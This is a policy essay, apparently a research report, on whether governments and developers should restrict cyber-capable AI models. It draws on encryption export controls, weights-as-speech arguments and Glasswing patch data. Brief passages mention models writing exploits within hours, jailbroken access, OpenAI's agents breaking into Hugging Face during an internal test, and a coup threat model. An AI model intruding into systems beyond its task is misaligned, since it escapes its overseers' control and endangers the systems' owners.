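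Shared tests would be a modest but useful start, because two countries can't restrict models above the same level of danger unless they measure it the same way. Nothing public suggests the two countries have discussed a common limit on publishing weights. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the uncontrolled spread of AI technology, on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, which leaves the terms open.

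They could also restrict publication without an agreement. Either side could easily check whether the other was keeping to such a limit, since a model that anyone can download is public. Checking whether an intelligence agency was using a restricted model would be much harder. Such a limit would hurt Chinese companies more than the leading American ones, which already keep their best models closed, so Beijing might want something in return.

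If both governments restricted their developers' models, the objection that rivals will catch up would be much weaker. Rival developers of closed models would still reach each new level of capability, but the governments could tell them whom to serve. The public would keep the weights it already had, including those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and could improve those models with further training and better scaffolds, but it would no longer receive a stronger model from China every few months.

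### Who else could publish such a model

The restriction would have to cover every capable developer in both countries, because each company that closes its models leaves more foreign users to competitors that stay open, so the last company still publishing has the most to gain. Under DeepSeek's policy, a stronger open-weight model from any competitor also raises the benchmark and makes it easier for DeepSeek to publish its own. If every competitor stopped publishing, the benchmark would stay the same and DeepSeek's next models would soon need the committee's approval.

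American companies could also fill the gap. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Nvidia and others are working with developers to expand access to open models. The US framework for pre-release review does not cover open-weight models, so the US government would need a new rule, or another use of export law, to stop an American developer from publishing a cyber-capable one.

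Developers outside the United States and China are short of computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that those two countries control about 90% of what frontier models need, which would leave about a tenth for everyone else. The cost of frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could afford what the leader spent roughly 1.8 to 3.3 years ago. Better training methods or starting from Chinese weights that are already public would shorten that delay, but it could still be much longer than the present lag of several months.

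A company might also leave China to escape its rules. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before it agreed to a sale to Meta in December 2025, but Beijing still had the deal reversed after a security review. The new draft would treat such a sale as a technology export. The remaining routes are theft and leaks, which no licence can prevent, and one stolen copy of a strong model's weights would be enough to make the model public.

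## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep encryption software out of foreign hands. This software, which is easily copied, as AI models are, scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed strong encryption as a weapon because it let foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages from American intelligence. It gave up most of these controls in January 2000, more than eight years after a strong encryption program first appeared free on the internet, and officials had several reasons for doing so. The episode therefore seems to give only limited support to people who expect restrictions on AI models to fail.

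### Encryption as a munition

Until late 1996, encryption with keys longer than 40 bits was on the Munitions List, the State Department's list of military goods, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes about 12 seconds for 40-bit keys, about nine days for 56-bit keys and around 10²⁰ years for 128-bit keys. American companies could therefore easily export only encryption that the NSA could break, and that eavesdroppers with much less money could soon break too.

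The controls also affected individuals. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Zimmermann said he became the target of a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software, in a declaration cited by the federal appeals court opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him, and a conviction could not have recalled the copies already abroad.

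Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, set the terms on which the Commerce Department would take over export controls on civilian encryption. According to a White House memorandum of the same day, people increasingly used encryption for legitimate private purposes, and the market mattered to the American economy. Like Lutnick thirty years later, Clinton provided for a reversal, in his case by returning encryption to the Munitions List if a new statute did not allow adequate controls. The Bureau of Export Administration, the predecessor of the bureau that issued the 2026 order, carried out the transfer that December in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

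The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) and *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) describe how the limits then rose in stages. In the table below, "key recovery" means a way for someone other than the user, such as police with a court order, to obtain the key.

| Period | What companies could export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
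| From December 1996 | Keys of up to 56 bits, if the company planned to add key recovery |
| From December 1998 | 56-bit keys to almost anyone, and 128 bits or more to banks, health institutions and online merchants in 46 countries |
| From January 2000 | Any key length to private users, and retail products to governments too, except in seven countries |

### Foreign availability

The catch-up argument had a basis in the law of the time. The Export Administration Act of 1979 generally discouraged controls on goods that foreign buyers could get in similar quality elsewhere, a condition called foreign availability. Clinton's order exempted encryption from this test. He determined that exports could harm national security even where foreigners sold comparable products, and that examining the facts publicly or in court would expose secrets. The Commerce Secretary could still consider whether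 foreign products were available but did not have to.

Clinton thus took one of the approaches Hoefer describes for AI, restricting a dangerous capability no matter what else is available. An exporter could no longer win in court by showing that a foreign rival sold the same thing, so foreign availability could affect the controls only through politics and the market.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries about a year and a half earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms. At least 36 used Blowfish, which Bruce Schneier, now a critic of restrictions on AI models, had designed and published.

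An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey. The researchers found products by asking on mailing lists and searching the web, so their count shows what products existed but gives little indication of how widely foreigners bought them. They judged the foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

The bureau still maintained in its 2000 report that only a small number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption, and that these countries generally shared American security concerns. The survey is hard to reconcile with these claims, although a few friendly countries such as Britain, Germany and Canada made many of the products. The bureau also had to justify the controls in that report, which is a reason to give its claims less weight.

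### Lost sales and online commerce

Hoffman and colleagues reprint a 1998 report in which a presidential advisory committee shows how the controls cost American companies sales of whole systems, not just of encryption. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, so a German start-up called Brokat sold it to them. Brokat soon had half the European market for internet banking, and encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue.

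In fiscal year 1999, the Commerce Department approved 1,517 licence applications worth about $3.7 billion and denied 20 worth about $13 million. These figures understate the effect of the controls because they leave out customers who expected delays or weak encryption and so never approached an American company. Some foreign companies encouraged that expectation in their advertising.

Online commerce gave many more companies a reason to oppose the export controls. A shop that wanted to take card payments from abroad needed its foreign customers and their banks to have strong encryption, even if it sold no software. The US government responded in December 1998 with exemptions for banks and online merchants.

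Parts of the security establishment also changed their minds. The White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999) announced the new policy that September. At the briefing, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said his department had written the policy's first draft. He described the department as the largest organisation operating in cyberspace and as vulnerable there as anyone. Attorney General Janet Reno accepted that more criminals and terrorists would use encryption as a result of the change.

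The administration was also under pressure from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both chambers had approved bills to loosen the controls. Hamre objected that these bills would end the government's technical reviews and its reports on where products went. A press commentary reposted on the Information Security News mailing list questioned whether Congress was the real reason for the policy change, since opponents could block the bills in the Senate and Clinton had threatened a veto. It suggested that Vice President Gore's presidential ambitions were the reason instead. That is speculation, but officials had little reason to mention electoral motives at a press briefing.

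### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department said he needed one for both his academic paper and his program. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Daniel Bernstein. The majority held that source code can be expression because programmers write it for other people to read. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, meaning that the author needed official permission before publishing. American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional.

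Officials could refuse a licence to export encryption whenever the export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the court considered hardly any limit. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court. The rules exempted source code printed on paper but covered the same code on a floppy disk.

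According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government changed its rules before the hearing. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge, so the opinion never became binding precedent.

The new rules let anyone publish free source code online without review, as long as they told the bureau where to find it, which they could do by email. The bureau said it made this change partly to adjust to open-source development, but the risk of losing again in court is at least as plausible a reason.

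### What decided the outcome

The record best supports the view that foreign competition and online commerce together were the decisive cause. Foreign availability was not enough by itself, because Clinton knew about it in 1996 and kept the controls anyway. By 1999 it had become much harder to ignore. The Bureau of Export Administration's actions in 2000 are good evidence of this. In January it promised that if the European Union freed trade in encryption, it would make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage. After a July announcement, the bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* ended the 30-day wait for exports to the EU and eight other countries.

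Bernstein's lawsuit explains the special treatment of source code better than it explains the other relaxations of export controls. The Commerce Department had allowed exports of 128-bit encryption to banks and merchants about four months before the appeals court ruled, although by then Bernstein had won in the lower court.

The government kept a one-time technical review of many products, some reporting requirements, the ban on exports to seven countries, and the licence requirement for non-retail sales to foreign governments. When a reporter asked why, Hamre answered, "Because we insisted on it." A company could normally ship to private customers 30 days after it submitted a complete request for review. The US executive order of June 2026 also allows the government 30 days with a new model. If AI policy follows the encryption precedent, the most likely result is a short review and then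 general availability, with some controls remaining.

### How far the comparison holds

A student could write strong encryption software from published mathematics, and people in dozens of countries did. Very few companies outside the United States and China have the computing power to train a frontier AI model. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore cut off most of the foreign supply of cyber-capable models to US users, which was never possible with encryption.

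The United States also sought a wider agreement on export controls. In December 1998, it and the 32 other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits, which members had previously been free to export. But each government still decided how to license such software, and in January 2000 the United States itself allowed its export to private users almost everywhere.

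Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can copy the model without paying to train it, which makes it much more like PGP, although running it takes better hardware than PGP did. A closed model is easier to control than encryption was, because the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

A cyber-capable model also differs from strong encryption because it helps attackers as well as defenders. Encryption protects a bank as soon as the bank installs it, and it does not give criminals a way into other banks. Its main drawback was that police and intelligence agencies could read fewer messages. A government could therefore reasonably accept the spread of encryption but not of such a model. Even so, the Defense Department could change its mind about these models as it did about encryption, because the military depends on vulnerable commercial software and may decide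 that it gains more from widespread patching than from exclusive access.

### Nuclear material and intrusion software

Nuclear weapons show that control can last when the scarce ingredient is physical. Much of the basic science has been public for decades. In an American government experiment that ended in 1967, a few young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible bomb design from unclassified sources. To build the bomb, they would still have needed plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which takes a large industrial plant to make. Inspectors can weigh stocks of these materials, which can't be copied. Eight decades after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons.

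Control of nuclear information has been less successful. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

AI chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But a bomb always needs some minimum amount of fissile material, whereas better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Nuclear history therefore supports controlling who can train a frontier model, but it suggests that controlling a model whose weights are already public is unlikely to work.

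The attempt to control hacking tools is a closer precedent. In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls connected with "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to extract data or run an attacker's commands. They were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. They controlled the systems that create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but deliberately left the software itself uncontrolled.

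Security researchers objected when the Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015. To report a flaw, a researcher often has to show how to exploit it, and the software's maker may be in another country. Under the proposal, even colleagues in different offices of one company might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit. Commerce abandoned the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who later read Amazon's report on Fable 5, was a technical expert on the American delegation.

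In 2017 the members exempted information shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. Commerce issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule allows many exports without a licence but is stricter for certain countries and government customers.

This delay arose because officials had trouble writing a definition that covered attackers' tools but left out defenders' work, rather than because of foreign availability. AI safeguards face the same difficulty. The controls are also a poor fit for frontier models because they cover products "specially designed" for intrusion software, and a general assistant is not one. China, the other country that produces frontier models, does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

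### Whether model weights are speech

If the US government tried to stop an American developer from publishing a cyber-capable model's weights, the developer could make Bernstein's argument. Courts would then have to decide whether weights are more like source code or more like a machine.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues for the second view, on the grounds that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. This seems right about ordinary use, since nobody learns how to attack a network by reading a model's weights, although some researchers do study weights to find out how models work.

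Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on dangerous model weights targets what the weights do, not any message. Clinton used the same reasoning in 1996, when he ordered officials to control encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it might contain. This reasoning did not persuade the majority in Bernstein's case, but that case was about source code. The majority was also fragile, since Judge Bright, who supplied its second vote, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code is often not expressive, according to Internet Library. Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that the court stressed that not all software is expression.

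*The Open Weight Paradox* argues more confidently that the First Amendment limits what the government can do, because courts have repeatedly protected computer code. That probably stretches the cases too far, since they concerned code that people had written. The essay also notes that Commerce's last attempt to control model weights, a rule it began to rescind in May 2025, let developers publish open weights without a licence. The department's stated reason was that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks, so it could decide differently about a more dangerous model.

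Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. Judging by the faults that the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules, these would be a definite standard for refusing a licence, a deadline for every decision and a right to go to court. A licensing law with these protections would be more likely to survive if judges decided that weights are speech. It could still fail, because the government would also have to justify stopping publication at all.

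## Effects of restriction on defenders, allied countries and the concentration of power

Even if the courts let a government restrict a cyber-capable model, the restriction could do more harm than good. Supporters want selected defenders to fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Critics worry about defenders who aren't selected, allied countries that can suddenly lose access, and the power that restriction gives to a few companies and agencies.

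### Flaws found and flaws patched

Early access helps only if it leads to patches. In May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company said progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and patch flaws.

The figures for open-source software support this. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them (6%), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (12%). Although the patched share had doubled, the number of unpatched flaws had tripled to almost 4,500. Maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month, and at that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more.

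Maintainers did only slightly better with the worst flaws. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them as high or critical in severity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, and some had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

A harsher assessment by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or less than 1%. That comparison is unfair, because the larger number seems to be what Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates, meaning every crash or suspected flaw that the model produced before anyone checked it. The 217, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger, also looks out of date, because VulnCheck itself found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public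 catalogue of known flaws.

Attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws in time.

In June, Schneier found it suspicious that so few patches had appeared, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not document (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Part of the explanation is that Anthropic follows an industry custom and normally withholds the details of a flaw for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so the public record lags the work by months.

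The public record also omits what may be the project's largest benefit, the fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that these companies patch quietly, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The companies have security staff and control their own code, so they can probably make better use of a head start than volunteers can, though the public figures are not enough to confirm this.

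### Defenders outside the selected group

Nearly all large companies run open-source software, but some critical projects have only a few unpaid maintainers, or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

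Giving a strong model to more researchers would therefore do little for these projects, and might lengthen their backlogs. They mostly need people to check reports and write patches. Anthropic has the same shortage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws. It therefore began offering maintainers a scanner, which gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to check the results themselves. Of 34 reports that the curl project assessed, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor, and nine were still undecided.

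The critics' argument is stronger for small software companies. A regional firm that writes programs for dentists can't expect a Glasswing partner to search its code, so it needs access itself. Anthropic's lower tiers of vetted access now partly address this objection, though a small firm still has to learn that they exist and have someone who can use the model.

Patches also create a danger, because attackers can often work out a flaw by studying its fix. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A Red Hat manager says in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Once attackers have a comparable model,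 they could have weeks after each patch is published to attack companies that have not installed it. This seems a good reason to keep restrictions on writing exploits for longer than those on finding flaws.

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends combining trusted access with much faster repair. It proposes that Congress fund the groups least able to repair their own systems, including open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. There is already some private funding. IBM and Red Hat described their joint patching effort, Project Lightwell, as a $5 billion programme with 20,000 engineers.

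The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, doubts that governments will both restrict models and strengthen defences. Its paper *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restriction uses up time, money and political attention that should go into defences. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the agency asked in the June executive order to help rural hospitals and local utilities. The cut is hard to reconcile with that request, but it doesn't show that restriction caused the neglect of defences, since an export order costs a government very little.

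### Allied countries after the June order

Foreign customers, like American ones, lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy, and that customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Ordinary plans for a supplier's failure did not help, because Anthropic could not restore the service without breaking the law. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

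The immediate damage to foreign defences was probably small. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say the security risk lies in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings. A cut-off lasting many months would be more serious, especially if attackers kept using open-weight models and jailbroken accounts while defenders lost their best tools.

Few countries could replace the models they lost access to. The United States and China hold most of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Britain has strong researchers and a respected testing institute, but a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as its Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts.

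Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise other countries to give up on matching the leaders and to build several layers of protection:

| Layer | What it protects against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees negotiated with producer states | Sudden withdrawal of a model | Not estimated |
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models for essential services | Loss of a foreign online service | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
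| A national testing body and trained staff | Inability to judge or use the models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Patching, monitoring and control of passwords | Most of the attacks seen so far | Not estimated |

They also suggest using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keeping copies of open weights at home, since a government can close a download site as easily as an online service. A copy is of little use without the hardware to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for Kimi K3. As a substitute, that model would be adequate for reading logs or reviewing code but poor for testing a browser's defences, because it is weak at writing exploits.

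A producer state could reduce the harm without giving up much. Woodward and Rogoyski want it to publish its criteria for restriction, and to help developers maintain access for allied security agencies and infrastructure operators when it closes general access. Lutnick's second letter, of 26 June, did something similar, but mainly for institutions in the United States.

### Data centres in exchange for access

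In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht expects much greater harm than a few lost weeks. He fears that countries without frontier AI will stay fairly comfortable but fall steadily further behind, until they have little to trade and no influence. He argues that a two-month delay might compound if firms with the newest model use it to improve their research and production before anyone else can. In contests such as hacking or financial trading, last year's model is not good enough against an opponent with the newest one.

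His argument assumes, but does not try to prove, that AI will transform the whole economy and that American developers will capture most of the gains. If AI is an ordinary useful technology, a country that gets each model two months late will lose little. The argument is more convincing for cyber conflict, where an opponent's strength already matters, although even there much defensive work does not need the best model.

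American developers are short of computing power, and many allied countries can offer sites, electricity or money for data centres. As a remedy, Leicht proposes that these countries ask in return for the same models that American customers get, at the same time. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said a country could probably make such a deal if it offered a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.

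He would rather bargain with the companies than with the US government, because the government can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. A technology agreement with Britain faltered after American negotiators brought up food standards. A developer that depended on a foreign data centre would also have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the country hosting it.

This deal would not have prevented the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, which Leicht accepts was consistent with equal access because Americans lost the model too. It also would not cover restricted models such as Mythos 5, for which he thinks allied firms would have to meet American security standards and limit their ties to China. The deal therefore protects best against a government that wants to favour its own companies, and much less against one that fears a model. The loss of a data centre abroad might not deter a government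 willing to switch off its own country's leading product.

### Building a rival or turning to China

Satellite navigation is a precedent for countries that decide to build their own AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. The possibility of losing access led Europe to build Galileo, even though the United States had not cut off its allies. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on alternatives to GPS.

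The precedent helps explain why countries might want their own frontier model, but it is weaker evidence that they could afford one. Leicht guesses that a coalition of wealthy democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one. He thinks they could find the money in principle, but that no treasury would currently pay its share, because the project has no clear customers and Washington might pressure them to stop it.

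A cheaper project could stay a few months behind the best models and publish its weights. Leicht objects that this would give every new capability to terrorists and hostile states on a fixed schedule and undercut American companies, so Washington would probably oppose it. It also would not solve the problem he worries about most, the few months in which others have better models.

That leaves open-weight models, and the best of them are Chinese. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that American restrictions will push developing countries towards them. It mentions that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. These are signs of demand, but low prices and easy adaptation could explain it even if no one feared an American cut-off.

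RUSI made this argument in June, before Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship and before other Chinese developers removed cyber functions. A country that turned to China now would be relying on another producer state that could change its policy. Washington might also interfere. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Most countries will probably keep buying American models while they can and store Chinese weights as a backup. This would cost American companies some sales, but it would be far from a general switch to Chinese models.

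### The case for public authority

The drawbacks of restriction do not by themselves justify letting companies release whatever they like. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, written in April, argues that the public was lucky that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, because no regulator had made it do so and the next developer might choose differently or publish its model's weights. People whose hospitals and power grids are at risk had no say in the decision. The article also cites press reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos, which suggests that even a well-intentioned company may fail to keep its model secure.

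The essay proposes regulating AI through computing power, because few firms make the chips and few cloud providers run them. A government would license very large training runs and require developers to assess the risks before starting one. A regulator could also test a finished model and block its release if it exceeded a threshold set in advance. The essay cites as an example the threshold in a California law of at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, although that law only requires companies to report.

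This would give officials clearer limits than Lutnick had in June, but the proposal has several weaknesses:

- The computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, by an estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. After two years, a model with the same abilities would need only an eighth as much, so a fixed threshold would miss it.
- A regulator that steps in only before release cannot prevent accidents inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.
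- It is hard to predict how many deaths a general-purpose model will cause, so officials would still need a lot of discretion.

RUSI objects to how the US government has used its power. It sees the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the export order as economic coercion of an American company, and says little about regulation. Each developer negotiates alone, and one that has just received such a designation can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Others may not want to refuse, because being a trusted partner of the government is good for business. Officials can therefore gradually shape what companies sell without passing any law.

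RUSI does not oppose restricted access itself, but it wants published standards, shared across companies and countries, for who may use a model, for what purpose and for how long. It also asks whether a cyber review requires the 30 days in the June executive order or whether that was just what the two sides could agree on.

### Exclusive access and coups

The Stimson Center warns that restriction concentrates control of AI in a few companies and agencies. The most extreme concern is that exclusive access could make a coup easier. People who seize power unlawfully usually need many accomplices to stop others from resisting. A model that can break into many systems at once might reduce the number needed. A small group could use it to cut communications at a decisive moment or, in a country whose army relied on autonomous weapons, to disable enough of those weapons to keep loyal forces from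 responding.

No public test comes close to showing this. The models AISI tested attacked simulated networks without human defenders, and few armies depend on fully autonomous weapons. But CSIS relays a report that Mythos was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. If the report is accurate, the systems a government needs in a crisis are more exposed than AISI's results suggest.

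The coup argument also supports some restriction. General availability would give the same tools to far more groups, including some that want to overthrow a government. Early access for banks, cloud providers and telephone companies, by contrast, would make their systems harder to disrupt. The most dangerous arrangement is probably exclusive use by the state or by a developer's own staff, because the people best placed to abuse the model would then be the only ones who had it, and outsiders might not know what it could do.

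Publishing a model's weights would not fully prevent the concentration of power, because power also depends on how many copies someone can run. A government or company with a thousand times as many chips as its critics could still overwhelm them with the same model. Giving many independent, vetted organisations access, and keeping records that outsiders can audit, seems to protect better against a coup than either state control or general availability.

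### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. If attackers already had an equal model, even firm supporters of state control would have little reason to keep the original from defenders. If Glasswing's partners could show that they had patched most of their serious flaws before rivals caught up, the Stimson Center's claim that restriction wastes valuable time would be much weaker. Sales figures will eventually help show whether allies would leave American suppliers.

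Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a strict licensing system prevented several attacks on hospitals each year but gave one agency lasting control over who could use the best models. Some people would accept that trade-off, while others would tolerate more attacks to keep power dispersed. Similarly, an American official might think it right to protect American systems first, even if a hospital in Lisbon had to wait, but Woodward and Rogoyski would object.

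People also differ about who has the right to decide. Just Security's complaint about Anthropic would apply even if the company had made every choice correctly, because voters cannot remove its managers. An elected government has a better claim to decide, but it weakens that claim when it keeps its criteria secret and uses its powers against a company that has quarrelled with it.

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The Stimson Center grants that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and Just Security wants officials to act under a law with limits fixed in advance. They disagree most about releasing model weights openly, which the Stimson Center wants to encourage and Just Security considers irreversible. A government can lift a restriction on an online service if it proves mistaken, as the United States lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days. Uncertainty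 about the facts is therefore a stronger reason for caution about publishing a model's weights than about selling access to it.

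## What would predict whether strong models stay generally available

By December 2026, several restrictions on strong models had ended and others were still in force. Comparing them helps show which conditions keep a model from the public, though the cases are few and two companies account for most of them.

### How the restrictions compare

| Case | Who restricted it, and how | Lead over rivals | Could cyber functions be separated? | How long it lasted | What ended it |
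|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | US government, export licences | Small by 1999 | Does not apply | Over eight years after PGP appeared | Foreign competition and online commerce |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI kept back the full version | Unclear | Does not apply | Nine months | OpenAI's own decision |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, partner list | About three weeks over GPT-5.5 | Not at first | Two months, until a similar model went on sale | Better filters, perhaps also lower running costs |
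| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department, export order | None on the disputed flaws, by Anthropic's tests | Disputed | 18 days | A new filter and four commitments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Unknown | OpenAI limited the whole model | Weeks, by OpenAI's plan | OpenAI called it a temporary step |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, filters and vetted access | Unknown | Yes | Since September 2026 | Still in force |
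| Chinese open-weight models | Tencent and Moonshot removed cyber functions; Alibaba withheld weights | None over the best US models | Partly | Since autumn 2026 | Still in force |
| Anthropic's newest model | Anthropic delayed the release | Unknown | Not well enough yet, by Anthropic's account | At least six weeks from 30 November | Still in force |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview much as OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, although the law firm Paul Weiss calls Anthropic's decision a first. The government's involvement in 2026 was new. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers the administration had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol at first. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

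Restrictions on a whole AI model have been short. The two from 2026 that clearly ended did so within about two months. Restrictions on cyber functions alone have lasted longer, and Anthropic and OpenAI still reserve their strongest cyber functions for vetted users. This is consistent with restrictions being harder to keep up when they inconvenience more paying customers, because blocking exploits affects far fewer people than withdrawing the model.

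Competition helped to end the encryption controls, but in the AI cases the immediate cause was a better filter, an agreement or the developer's own decision. Competition may still have mattered, since Anthropic knew when it put Fable 5 on sale that customers could buy GPT-5.5.

### A worked example of lag and patching time

The benefit of restricting a model depends largely on how long other developers take to match it and how long defenders need to patch. If other developers catch up quickly, that favours general availability, because withholding the model soon stops working. Slow patching is a reason to withhold it for longer, but only while attackers lack an equally good model.

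Anyone can observe the lag by giving new and old models the same test. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, expected the United States to lead by only about two months on three measures of general ability on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI later estimated that open-weight models lag by 6 to 7 months in cyber. Both estimates can be right because they concern different skills and different groups of followers.

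Patching time is harder to observe, since a patch protects people only once they install it. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported, although Leicht had expected defenders to deal with cyber risks fairly quickly. Sending a patch with the report may help. OpenAI did this for 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

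Suppose a developer finishes a cyber-capable model in month 0. Vetted defenders get it immediately and finish patching in month 3. Attackers get it when it goes on general sale, or get an equally good model in month 6 from another developer that has caught up, whichever comes first.

Attackers have three months to exploit unpatched flaws if the developer releases the model at once, and none if it waits three months. Waiting from month 3 to month 6 protects only the defenders who patch late. After month 6 the attackers have their own model, so withholding the original mainly excludes honest users. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that the defenders' tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme leaves them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

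The period of danger is the patching time minus either the withholding time or the lag, whichever is shorter, and it cannot fall below zero. If patching takes three months and the lag is one month, withholding reduces the period of danger only to two months, however long it continues. If the lag is 24 months, three months of withholding is enough, and continuing for the other 21 adds no protection for anyone who has already patched.

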